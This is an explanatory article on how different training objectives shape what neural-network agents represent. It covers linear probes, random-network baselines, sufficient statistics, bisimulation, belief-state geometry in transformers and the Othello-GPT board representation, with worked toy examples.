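# How Training Objectives Shape What Agents Represent

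## What does it mean to say that training shapes what an agent represents?

An artificial agent uses a neural network to turn observations into actions. Its representation is the pattern of activity that the network produces for a given input or history of inputs. A representation reflects some facts about the agent's world and omits others, depending in part on the training objective. The objective is the quantity that learning or selection increases or decreases, such as prediction error, reward, survival or success in communication. Researchers study its effect by training agents under different objectives and measuring what information their representations contain.

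*Reward, or the Observation Stream?* compares two ways of training an encoder, the part of a network that turns observations into a representation, in the jet engine simulator TurboSens. The engine's condition consists of wear, which drifts slowly, and fouling, a layer of dust and deposits that masks the wear and that the agent's own maintenance occasionally clears. The agent receives only noisy sensor readings, while the researchers can look up the true condition. An encoder trained on reward with a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), tracked the fouling and discarded the wear. An encoder trained to predict its own future representations, using a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), recovered the wear better and was insensitive to the fouling. The paper attributes the first result to the task, which requires the agent to react to fouling.

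Here, a representation tracks a variable if an observer can read the variable from it. The agent may not use that variable when it acts, and testing whether it does takes a different kind of experiment.

### The agent loop

The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward. As Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe it, the encoder maps one or more observations to a vector, a list of numbers. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions; given that vector, it assigns a probability to each available action. The value function gives the total future reward that the agent can expect from a state if it follows its policy:

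V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | the agent starts in state s]

Here r₀, r₁, … are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less. Each action changes the world, which produces a new observation, and the loop repeats.

Most agents see only part of the state they are in. The rest is hidden state, like the wear inside an engine, and the agent has to infer it from past observations. Some agents do this with a recurrent network, which carries activity forward from one step to the next. Others feed the encoder the last few observations together. Ideally, the agent infers a belief state, which is the probability distribution over hidden states given everything observed so far. A belief state can be small. In Car–Flag, a test task in *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026), the agent moves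 along a one-dimensional track, a hidden bit decides which end gives the reward, and a region partway along reveals the bit. Only three beliefs are possible: the agent does not yet know where the reward is, it knows the reward is at one end, or it knows the reward is at the other.

Such a system can change in two easily confused ways, which *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes for robots. While a robot is working, new observations can revise its estimate of where a cup is without altering its network's parameters (or "weights"), the adjustable numbers that determine how the network responds. Training alters the parameters. In Car–Flag, the agent's belief changes when it passes through the information region, but training determines whether any activity pattern in its network corresponds to that belief.

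### Four pressures on a network

Prediction supplies the most plentiful signal. The network predicts data it has not yet seen, and the training algorithm measures the error. Gradient descent then calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error, and adjusts the encoder and the predictor together. Some networks predict the next image pixel by pixel, while JEPA networks predict the encoder's representation of the future input (latent prediction), and neither method needs a reward.

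Task reward is usually sparser. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, trained agents on hidden automata, small machines that move between a few states as they read symbols. In one task the agent watches a string of 0s and 1s, chooses about half of the symbols itself, and receives a reward of 1 if the finished string contains an even number of 1s and 0 otherwise. The network must learn anything it learns about the running count from that final reward. Reward can also reach the encoder by different routes, so "trained on reward" can describe rather different signals. In *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PPO adjusted the encoder through errors in both the policy and the value estimate, whereas an algorithm called EXPO adjusted it only through the value estimate. Every pretrained encoder outperformed a randomly initialized one under PPO, but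 only one did under EXPO. The paper offers the difference in routes as a possible reason.

Some agents have survival as their only goal. *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning* (Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens, 2024) describes one that moves through a three-dimensional environment and sees it through a vision model. A designer can turn survival into a reward, and gradient descent then adjusts the weights as it would for any other task. Death can also directly remove an agent and its parameters from a population.

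Communication involves at least two networks. A sender observes something and emits a message, and a receiver acts on that message. Training rewards both if the action succeeds, and this reward signal adjusts the sender's encoder and the receiver's interpretation together. What the sender needs to encode therefore depends on the receiver's task and the information the receiver already has.

These pressures define what counts as success, but the network can change in response in two ways. In learning within a lifetime, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts one agent's weights as experience arrives, and gradient descent computes a separate correction for each weight. In selection across generations, an evolutionary algorithm scores whole agents, copies the better ones with random changes and discards the rest. It doesn't correct individual weights, and a useful representation spreads only because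 the agents that have it leave more copies. Experimenters can apply any of the four pressures in either way, or use selection to set the starting weights and learning to adjust them from there.

### How researchers read a representation

The most common tool is the linear probe. Researchers freeze the network, record its activity on many inputs for which they know the value of some variable, and fit a linear classifier or regression that predicts the variable from the activity. They then test the probe on inputs that were not used to fit it.

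Raw accuracy can flatter a probe, because a variable that rarely changes is easy to guess. Allchin corrects for this with a recovery score:

recovery = (accuracy − majority baseline) / (1 − majority baseline)

The majority baseline is the accuracy of always naming the most frequent value. Suppose a hidden state takes its most frequent value 60% of the time and a probe is right 80% of the time. Recovery is (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.5, so the probe achieves half of the possible improvement over the baseline. If the most frequent value occurred 80% of the time, the same accuracy would give a recovery of zero.

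Mutual information measures how much the representation reduces uncertainty about the variable, without assuming a particular decision rule. A fair binary variable carries log 2, or about 0.693 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) applied both measures to identical encoders in a small synthetic world where one unpredictable bit determined the correct action. After JEPA training, the probe scored 0.51, against 0.50 for chance, and the estimated information was 0.00 nats. When the training signal included reward labels, the probe scored 1.00 and the estimate was 0.69 nats. The estimator gives a lower bound, so an estimate of zero does not by itself prove that the information is missing, but it is more convincing when the probe also fails.

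Similarity analysis compares two networks without naming any variable in advance. In a common version, researchers show both networks the same inputs, record how alike each network's responses are for every pair of inputs, and correlate the two sets of results. A high correlation means that the networks group the inputs in similar ways, but it doesn't identify which property of the inputs they group by. Similarity can also arise without training. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) used a related measure of shared dimensions to examine randomly initialised versions of 79 vision architectures. These untrained networks shared far more structure with one another than expected by chance, although that structure differed strongly from what trained networks learn.

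In an intervention, researchers change the agent's internal activity and observe how the agent behaves. Allchin shifts the activity along the direction that a probe has associated with a hidden state, checks whether the agent's preferred action changes as the automaton's rules predict, and compares the result with that of a random shift of the same size. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes amnesic probing, a method from Elazar and colleagues that removes the information associated with a property and measures the effect on behaviour.

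### Why a readable variable may be unused

A network can carry information that no later computation uses. A probe can also detect a correlate of its target variable instead of the variable itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. In both cases the probe scores well, but its score is a poor guide to the network's behaviour.

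Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what a truthfulness probe detects in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and what affects the model's output. They decomposed the model's activity into separate features and deleted them in groups. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped the output in up to 27% of cases. Deleting equally large groups that mattered only to the probe changed the probe's reading but flipped the output in 6% of cases, compared with 1% for random groups.

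Some representations may appear unused only because the probe was fitted badly. In a finite sample, even a direction that the network does not use will correlate slightly with the target by chance. Ordinary least squares, the default method for fitting a linear regression, can give such a direction a large weight if the activity varies little along it. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that least-squares probes decoded their target but picked out directions that failed under intervention. In a toy transformer, this happened even with exhaustive data. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, produced directions close to those from a method that uses interventions to search for them.

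Results can differ even between training runs of the same agent. On a task where the string had to end in 101, Allchin's probe could decode the hidden state from the reward-trained agents, although their control was still poor. Editing the activity along the decoded direction produced the predicted action in 4% to 47% of cases across five training runs, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits. Three runs were above the random level, which is evidence that those agents use the state, but the other two were at the random level and provide no such evidence.

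### Why an untrained network is a necessary baseline

Showing that training shaped a representation requires a baseline for comparison, such as an untrained network. Random weights scramble an input but rarely destroy all the information in it, so a probe may be able to recover what is left.

In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) probed a network that had learned to build molecules step by step from a reward for drug-likeness. A linear probe on its activity accounted for 58.6% of the variance in drug-likeness, and probes trained on shuffled labels fell to chance, which ruled out memorisation. But the same kind of probe accounted for 58.1% on an identical architecture with random weights, and none of the eleven properties they tested gained more than 0.036 from training. Training had clearly changed the network, since the trained one generates high-reward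 molecules and the random one cannot, but these probes did not detect the change. The control used only one random initialisation, though the gaps are so small that more would be unlikely to change the conclusion.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a statistical test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a neuroscience demonstration in which a standard analysis found apparent social emotion in the brain scan of a dead fish. The test runs the same probe on B randomly reinitialised networks and computes

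p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of the language model BERT, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those of probes on 100 random copies of the network. Training did make a difference for the geographical location of place names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. Its input embeddings already held a good deal of spatial information, but probes on the final trained layers still scored clearly higher than probes on networks with the same embeddings and randomised later layers. Comparing a trained network with random ones isolates what training added, which is the part a training objective could explain.

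### Why a failed linear probe does not prove absence

A linear probe can find only information that is available from a weighted sum of the activity. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026), an extra training target made positions in a two-room environment harder for a linear probe to read but easier for a small nonlinear network. The representation held better information about position, but in a less linear form. Information may also be spread over time, so *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) includes a probe that reads three consecutive representations together.

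More powerful probes bring the opposite risk. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a sufficiently expressive probe can recover any property computable from the input, so its success means little without a control. The same paper treats a linear probe's failure to find a property as weak evidence that the property is absent. *Representation in large language models* (2025) calls the failure of every attempted probe strong though defeasible evidence of absence. The two positions are compatible because repeated failures with different probes are considerably stronger evidence than one failed linear probe.

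A variable can influence behaviour even when probes decode it poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision networks that count objects. In the middle layers, the activity at object locations influenced the answer, although probes could decode the count from it only weakly. In the final layers, probes could decode the count accurately, but the activity they decoded it from did not influence the answer.

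Interventions can also miss a unit's influence, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates with a small circuit. Two internal units, A and B, each copy a binary input X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off either unit alone doesn't change the output, because the other still carries the input. A researcher who tried only single deletions would conclude that neither unit matters. But setting A to 1 when X is 0 changes the output to 1, which shows that A does have an influence. A null result from one kind of edit can therefore reflect redundancy.

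When a probe fails to find a variable, the network may have been unable to represent it. Allchin tested for this by training the same architectures directly on the correct hidden state, using labels that a reward-trained agent never receives. A recurrent network learned the state perfectly, even on sequences four times as long as those in training, while a plain transformer fell to chance on longer strings in the even-or-odd task. Lack of capacity therefore could not explain a later failure by the recurrent network to learn the state from reward.

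## Which distinctions does each training objective require an agent to keep?

An objective puts pressure on a distinction only if losing that distinction would worsen the network's score. Statisticians have an exact term for a summary that loses nothing relevant. Someone who knows how many heads came up in ten tosses of a biased coin learns nothing more about the bias from the order of the tosses. The number of heads is therefore a sufficient statistic for the bias. In general, a function T of the data x is sufficient for a target Y if

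P(Y | x) = P(Y | T(x)) for every x.

A sufficient statistic T groups inputs that share a value of T into the same class. The complete record of the ten tosses is also sufficient, but its classes are finer than necessary. The minimal sufficient statistic has the coarsest classes of any sufficient statistic. For a training objective, Y is whatever the network has to get right, such as the next frame or the best action. An encoder has to keep the minimal statistic's classes distinct, but it can merge the inputs within each class without losing information about Y.

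In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) call an objective sufficient only if every representation that maximises it supports the best behaviour. An objective therefore fails if even one of those representations merges two states that need different actions.

### Classes for reconstruction and prediction

Under reconstruction, the network must recover its input, so two inputs can share a class only if they are the same observation.

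A sequence predictor can merge much more. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, put two histories h and h′ in the same class when they give the same distribution over futures:

P(future | h) = P(future | h′)

They call these classes causal states, though "causal" here means only that the past predicts the future. They prove, under fairly general conditions, that no coarser set of classes predicts as well and that the minimal set is unique. A belief state is a sufficient statistic in the same sense, because once the belief state is known, the full history adds no information about the future.

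The classes become finer as the prediction horizon grows. In a signal that repeats 0, 0, 1 forever, the next symbol is 0 both just after a 1 and one step later, so predicting one symbol ahead requires two classes. Predicting two symbols ahead requires three, because the next two symbols can be 0 0, 0 1 or 1 0.

The distinctions an agent must keep also depend on its architecture. A recurrent network needs all three classes even to predict one symbol at a time, because it carries forward only its activity, and without the third class it would lose the information about when the next 1 is due. A transformer can look back at earlier symbols at every step, so next-token training gives it no incentive to compress the history into one state, as Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) note in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. They add a second objective, which trains the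 transformer's final-layer activity to predict its own next value given the next token. They prove that if this activity perfectly predicts both the next token and its own next value, it must be a belief state.

Latent prediction alone doesn't require an agent to keep any distinctions. As Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bridging State and History Representations*, an encoder that maps every input to the same constant predicts its own next output perfectly. Designers rule this solution out by adding a term such as reward prediction or a penalty on low variance. The distinctions the encoder then keeps depend on the added term and on the world's dynamics, which researchers study with spectral analysis.

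### Classes for value and action

The states a reward-trained agent can merge depend on what it has to compute. The action value Q\*(s, a) is the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. An agent that estimates action values can merge two states only if every action has the same Q\* value in both. An agent that only has to act can merge any states that share a best action.

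Hlynsson and Wiskott (2021), in *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping*, illustrate the difference between predicting reward and choosing actions with a 3×3 grid in which the agent earns a reward for reaching the right-hand column. Predicting the discounted reward requires three classes of states, one per column, while choosing the best action requires only one, because moving right is optimal everywhere. If the goal moves to the middle column, the three-class representation still works, but an agent with only one class cannot tell whether to go left or right.

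Merging states that share a best action can also interfere with learning. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, review five ways to merge states, ranging from preserving the full one-step model to preserving only the best action. Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates action values from experience, finds an optimal policy when the merged states have the same action values. When they share only a best action, it can settle on a worse policy. An agent may therefore need to distinguish more states to learn a policy than to carry it out.

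Bisimulation is stricter than equality of action values. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, give the definition. States s and s′ are bisimilar if, for every action a and every bisimulation class C,

r(s, a) = r(s′, a) and P(C | s, a) = P(C | s′, a).

The definition refers to the classes it defines, but a simple procedure can find them. The procedure starts with all states in one class and separates those that give different rewards. It then separates states in the same class if they differ in their probabilities of leading to each class, and repeats this step until nothing changes.

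Exact equality is fragile. If two transition probabilities differ in the third decimal place, the states are not bisimilar, even though an agent could safely treat them alike. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) make a similar point in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*: exact merging achieves nothing in a world where no two situations are identical. Ferns and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance. In the form common in reinforcement learning, it satisfies

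d(s, s′) = maxₐ [ |r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + γ W(P(· | s, a), P(· | s′, a)) ].

W is the average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one distribution over next states into the other. Bisimilar states are at distance zero, and the optimal values of two states differ by at most d. Echchahed and Castro describe DBC, a method by Zhang and colleagues that trains the encoder to make distances between representations match bisimulation distances.

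Value equivalence applies the same reasoning to an agent's model of the world. A planning agent uses its model to compute Bellman updates, which add the reward expected now to the discounted value expected next:

T[v](s) = E[r + γ v(s′)]

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) calls two models value equivalent if they produce the same Bellman updates for every policy and value function in a given set. Adding policies or functions to the set leaves fewer models equivalent to the true one, until only the true one remains. Theorems about agents with many goals rely on a related idea.

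For a speaker, two observations belong in the same class if the same message would serve the listener equally well after either.

### A world with sixteen states

In an example world, each frame shows four binary features, giving 2⁴ = 16 states: which side food is on, the weather, a flickering light, and whether a predator is present. At each step, the food side and the weather each stay the same with probability 0.9, while separate fair coin flips set the flicker and the predator's presence. The agent sees the whole frame, which doesn't include its own body. It can go left, go right or hide, and none of these actions affects the four features.

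| Objective | Classes required | Features that define them |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the frame | 16 | all four |
| Predict the next frame | 4 | food side, weather |
| Collect food in episodes of fixed length | 2 | food side |
| Survive the current step | 2 | predator |
| Tell a listener the weather | 2 | weather |

Reconstruction requires 16 classes because all 16 frames differ. For next-frame prediction, the probability of each possible next frame is

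P(next frame | current frame) = P(food′ | food) × P(weather′ | weather) × ½ × ½.

If food is now on the left and the weather is sunny, any particular next frame with food on the left and sun has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × ¼ = 0.2025. A particular frame where both have changed has probability 0.0025. These probabilities don't depend on the current flicker or predator, so the predictor needs to distinguish only the four combinations of food side and weather. Predicting further ahead adds no classes, because flicker and predator never affect anything later.

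Under the food objective, the agent earns 1 when it goes to the side with food and 0 otherwise. Its action has no later consequences, so at each time step the action values depend only on the food side. An agent that always goes to the food earns 1 per step from every state, so a network that estimated only the optimal state value could merge all 16 states.

For a survival objective, suppose that a predator, if present, has a 50% chance of killing an agent that goes out, and that hiding has a 10% chance of being fatal because the burrow may collapse. The agent then does better to hide when a predator is present, which raises its chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.9, and to go out when there is no predator, which is perfectly safe. The best action therefore depends only on whether a predator is present. If the burrow were perfectly safe, the agent could always hide and would need only one class.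 If the agent could also starve, its viability function, which measures how far it remains within the conditions for staying alive, would depend on food too.

The speaker needs two messages, one for each kind of weather. All 16 states are equally common in the long run, so a frame carries 4 bits of information, of which the listener needs 1. *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (2019) uses these two quantities as the upper and lower bounds on the information in a successful message. The lower bound falls to zero if the listener can see the weather directly.

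For the food objective, bisimulation gives the same two classes as the action values. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no time limit, the bisimulation distance between a state with food on the left and one with food on the right satisfies d = 1 + 0.9 × 0.8d, so d ≈ 3.6. The two states have equal optimal values, so the distance can be a loose upper bound on the difference in value. A full transition table has 15 free probabilities for each of the 48 state–action pairs, or 720 in total. Under value equivalence, a model for planning for food needs only one number per pair, the probability that food will next be on the left. The other 672 degrees of freedom could take any permissible values without affecting the plan.

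Next-frame prediction omits the predator, the one feature an agent must represent to survive. Two theorems about sufficient representations don't rule this out, because each relies on a condition that isn't met here. Ni and colleagues proved that an encoder sufficient for predicting observations is also sufficient for bisimulation, and hence for action values. But their definition of such an encoder includes predicting the reward, which a network trained only to predict frames doesn't have to do. Rakelly and colleagues proved that maximising information about the next representation, given the current one and the action, is sufficient for any reward function that depends on the state alone. With such a reward function, an unpredictable predator could lower the present reward, but the agent couldn't use knowledge of the predator to choose a better action. In the survival task, the outcome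 depends on the predator and the action together, so the theorem doesn't apply. Nor does it apply to Pendharkar's synthetic world, where the agent earns a reward only if its action matches an unpredictable bit.

### Changing one assumption

Now suppose the agent gets no more food after it dies. Episodes last at most ten steps, the agent eats before any predator strikes, and the chances of death are the same as before. Let uₙ be the food the agent can expect from n further steps, before it knows whether a predator is present at the first. If a predator is present now and n steps remain afterwards, going to the food gives an expected total of 1 + 0.5uₙ and hiding gives 0.9uₙ, so hiding is better once uₙ exceeds 2.5. Working backwards from the end of the episode gives u₁ = 1, u₂ = 1.75, u₃ ≈ 2.31 and u₄ ≈ 2.73. The agent should therefore hide from predators until the last four steps, then go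 to the food even when a predator is present.

Before those last four steps, an agent must distinguish three classes to choose the best action: predator present, no predator with food on the left, and no predator with food on the right. It must distinguish four to represent the action values, because the value of going left depends on where the food is even when a predator is present. The optimal state value requires only two classes, predator or no predator, since the two food sides are symmetrical. In the last four steps, the agent should go to the food whether or not a predator is present, so its policy again requires only the food side. The time remaining can change which facts a policy requires, even though the world and the reward stay the same.

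A different change affects the predictor. Suppose that predators wound instead of killing, that a predator wounds an agent that is outside half of the time, and that a wound shows in the next frame and then heals. The frame now has five binary features and 32 states. A predictor that also receives the agent's action needs eight classes, because the next frame depends on the food side, the weather and whether a predator is present now. The predator's next appearance is as unpredictable as before, but its current presence now affects whether the next frame shows a wound. The classes for the food objective stay the same, because wounds don't affect that reward.

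### Why a network may not learn exactly the required distinctions

Rakelly and colleagues tested whether encoders lose the distinctions that their training objective doesn't require. They trained encoders on 50,000 transitions from a video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit, then froze them and trained agents on the resulting representations. One objective was to identify the action that led from one state to the next. This doesn't require the fruit's position, because the agent doesn't control the fruit, and a decoder recovered the position poorly. In another version of the game, the paddle had a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit. When the objective related successive states without including the action, a decoder recovered the gripper's state only at about chance, because a single action sets it and the previous state doesn't help predict it. Agents trained on these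 representations performed poorly on the corresponding games. A third objective, which related successive states and included the action, preserved both features.

But an encoder need not discard surplus information. In the 16-state world, the current food side provides 0.53 bits about the next food side, and the current weather provides 0.53 bits about the next weather, so a representation that keeps both carries 1.06 bits about the next frame. An optimal predictor must keep both, but it can keep or drop the flicker, which adds no information about the next frame. *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* notes that many sets of states generally predict optimally, and that the causal states are the simplest of these. Finding the flicker in a next-frame predictor with a probe would therefore be consistent with the theory.

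The definition also includes distinctions that hardly affect the score. If the weather persisted with probability 0.51 instead of 0.9, a perfect predictor would still have to track it, but the gain from doing so would fall from 0.53 bits to about 0.0003. Training could easily stop before a network learned a distinction that improved its score so little. A list of required distinctions should therefore include how much losing each one would worsen the score.

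When a network has too little capacity for every required distinction, the details of the loss determine which ones it keeps. Suppose the 16-state encoder could store only one bit and had to minimise pixel error. If the weather changed the whole sky and the predator occupied a few pixels, storing the weather would reduce the error most. Echchahed and Castro describe this as a common failure of reconstruction, in which irrelevant detail crowds out small but important features. Similarly, Grimm and colleagues proved that even when a limited class of models contains one that is exactly right for planning, a different one can fit the observed transitions best.

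Extra capacity doesn't make a model keep a distinction that its objective leaves optional. When Pendharkar enlarged the JEPA representation from 16 to 1,024 dimensions, a probe's accuracy on the unpredictable bit rose only from 0.51 to 0.56. Reconstruction, which requires the bit, preserved it perfectly.

Training can also fail to produce a representation that the objective requires and the network could hold. When Pendharkar labelled 1% of transitions with their rewards, the probe reached 0.72, and with 5% it reached 1.00. The bit determined the reward in both cases, but the network did not learn it reliably from 1% of the labels. DBC has a similar problem when rewards are rare, because almost every trajectory early in training has zero reward, so the encoder can treat all states as bisimilar and collapse them. When Rakelly and colleagues filled the background of the catching game with randomly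 placed coloured circles, agents trained from pixels on reward alone performed poorly, although that reward depends directly on where the fruit is.

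## What do agents trained to predict come to represent?

In the sixteen-state world, a predictor could ignore the predator because a fresh coin flip set its presence at every step. Many real threats persist, and an agent may hear one without seeing it. Suppose a predator is either near or far. At each step, a bush rustles with probability 0.8 if the predator is near and 0.2 if it is far. The predator then stays where it is with probability 0.9. A network hears only rustles and silences and has to predict which comes next. If it used only the latest sound, it would give a 64% chance of another rustle after any rustle. If it used the last two sounds, it would give 70% after two rustles and 54% after a silence and then a rustle, because the earlier rustle makes it more likely that the predator is near. To predict as well as possible, the network therefore has to infer how likely the predator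 is to be near.

### Two steps of belief updating

The ideal inference is a belief state, and Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give a compact formula for updating it. Let η be a row of probabilities, one for each hidden state. For each possible observation x, let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, starting in state i, produces x and moves to state j. After observing x, the new belief is

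η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator adds up the entries of the numerator. That sum is also the probability that the observer gave to x beforehand, which means that the same calculation supplies the prediction.

For the predator, the first two columns of numbers form the matrix for a rustle and the last two form the matrix for silence:

| Starting state | Rustle, then near | Rustle, then far | Silence, then near | Silence, then far |
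|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Far | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.72 |

The observer starts with η = (0.5, 0.5) and hears a rustle. The numerator is (0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.02, 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.18) = (0.37, 0.13). Dividing by the sum, 0.50, gives a 74% chance that the predator is near. After a silence, the numerator is (0.74 × 0.18 + 0.26 × 0.08, 0.74 × 0.02 + 0.26 × 0.72) = (0.154, 0.202), and dividing by 0.356 gives (0.43, 0.57). The same two sounds in the opposite order would give (0.57, 0.43), so the number of rustles is not a sufficient statistic here, unlike the number of heads for the biased coin.

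### Belief states inside transformers

Shai and colleagues looked for such beliefs in small transformers trained only to predict the next symbol. Their first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits three symbols. A belief about the hidden state can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Seeing a symbol updates the belief, and each symbol's update maps the whole triangle into a smaller region inside it. Applying the three updates repeatedly, in every possible order, produces a fractal, a pattern that repeats at finer and finer scales.

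The researchers fitted a linear regression from the 64 numbers in the transformer's final layer to the correct belief for each input. This revealed a two-dimensional plane in which the network's activity reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it also appeared in held-out inputs when they fitted the regression to only 20% of the data. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle, so the method alone does not create the fractal.

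In Mess3, different beliefs imply different predictions for the next symbol, so a network that stored only its next prediction could show the same pattern. A second process can distinguish storing beliefs from storing only the next prediction. It emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 only if the first two differ, and repeats. An observer who doesn't know where the cycle began can pass through 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit and differ only in their predictions for later bits. The transformer kept these distinctions. Distances between its representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) and matched distances between next-bit predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31).

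No single layer held all of this information, but a regression on all the layers together recovered it. The final layer only has to supply the next prediction, so it can drop the rest. Training produced the linear layout, but the task does not require it, since a hand-built transformer solves this process without one. The processes had only three to five hidden states, and the study did not test whether the network carries out the update formula internally.

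*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) found a similar division between layers. Its networks predict the next step of a random walk that must end at a fixed point, or at one of two, after 20 steps. The walker's position and the time determine the probability of every possible future. In the transformers, a linear readout could recover both right after the first attention block, which gathers information from earlier steps. Later layers turned them into next-step probabilities. Recurrent networks predicted equally well but did not form a separate stage of this kind.

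### What next-latent prediction adds

Teoh and colleagues add a second objective to next-token training, meant to gather the relevant history into a single state. They tested it on random taxi routes through Manhattan, written as sequences of turns. Both the standard transformer and the one with the added objective always chose a legal turn on routes like those in training, so that test could not show whether either had learned the street map.

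A harder test gives the network two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. If the network represents the intersection, it should continue both routes in the same way. The added objective raised the rate of identical continuations from 65% to 71% and reduced the effective number of dimensions in the network's activity from 160 to 53. It also raised the share of valid routes under forced random detours from 85% to 95%.

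In this experiment, the added objective also trained the network to predict further ahead, which probably explains part of this gain. A transformer trained to predict several future tokens, with no latent target, used 58 dimensions and did equally well on detours. But it continued the paired routes identically only 64% of the time, so that test gives the strongest evidence that latent prediction itself helps. Predicting one latent step ahead was enough to help on a collection of short stories, where probes on the resulting network predicted distant tokens better than probes on a standard transformer.

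### Worlds made of separate parts

A belief about the whole world quickly becomes too large to manage. Ten independent predators, each near or far, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint arrangements, so it takes 1,023 numbers to specify a general belief about them. Because the predators are independent, an agent can instead keep a separate belief about each one, which takes only ten numbers.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether a transformer represents several hidden processes jointly or separately. They ran five processes in parallel, each with a three-dimensional state, and combined their outputs into a single token from a vocabulary of 432. Nothing in the token marked the five parts. A joint representation would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate ones would vary in 5 × 2 = 10.

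At the start of training, it took about 100 dimensions to cover 95% of the variance in the network's activity. That number fell to 11, close to the 10 predicted for a factored representation and far below the 135 a joint representation would need. The network came to represent each process along its own directions, nearly at right angles to those of the other processes. Networks with 480 dimensions, more than enough for the joint representation, gave similar results.

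Separate beliefs about each part lose no information as long as each observation updates each part independently. This condition was broken in an experiment where random tokens replaced some of the genuine ones. A genuine token is informative about all five processes and a random one about none, so an ideal observer's beliefs about the processes become correlated, which separate beliefs cannot capture. The transformers' representations still moved to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and with more noise they later expanded to recover the lost information. This suggests that transformers learn the factored form first even when it predicts less well. Recurrent networks also favoured factored representations, though less clearly as they grew larger. The experiment doesn't show whether the transformers represent hidden states or only upcoming outputs, because in these processes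 each part's state and its next-output probabilities determine one another.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence that prediction recovers a hidden world is older and comes from the board game Othello. Players place discs to trap lines of their opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the names of the squares played, never the board or the rules. The moves determine the board exactly, so the ideal belief state puts all its probability on one board.

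The network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation cannot explain this, since a version trained without one of the four possible opening moves erred only 0.02% of the time. A nonlinear probe misclassified as few as 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% in a randomly initialised network. Linear probes misclassified more than 20%, so Li and colleagues concluded that the board representation was nonlinear.

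*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the linear probes had been trained to predict the wrong variable. Probes for black and white discs reached about 75% accuracy, but probes for the current player's and the opponent's discs reached 99.6%. The network encodes each square relative to the player to move. This suits the task because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players.

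*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) calculates how accurate a probe could be from knowing where players had placed discs, without working out which discs had changed colour. The linear black-and-white probe fell below that level. The relative probe covered 92% of the distance from that level to perfect accuracy, which is much better evidence that the network tracks these colour changes.

Interventions showed that the network uses its representation of the board. Li and colleagues altered the network's activity until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. For boards that legal play could never produce, it reduced errors from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues achieved much the same result by simply adding the probe's direction for the desired disc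 to the activity. But late in the game, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board, so the board does not explain every prediction and the network may also use shortcuts.

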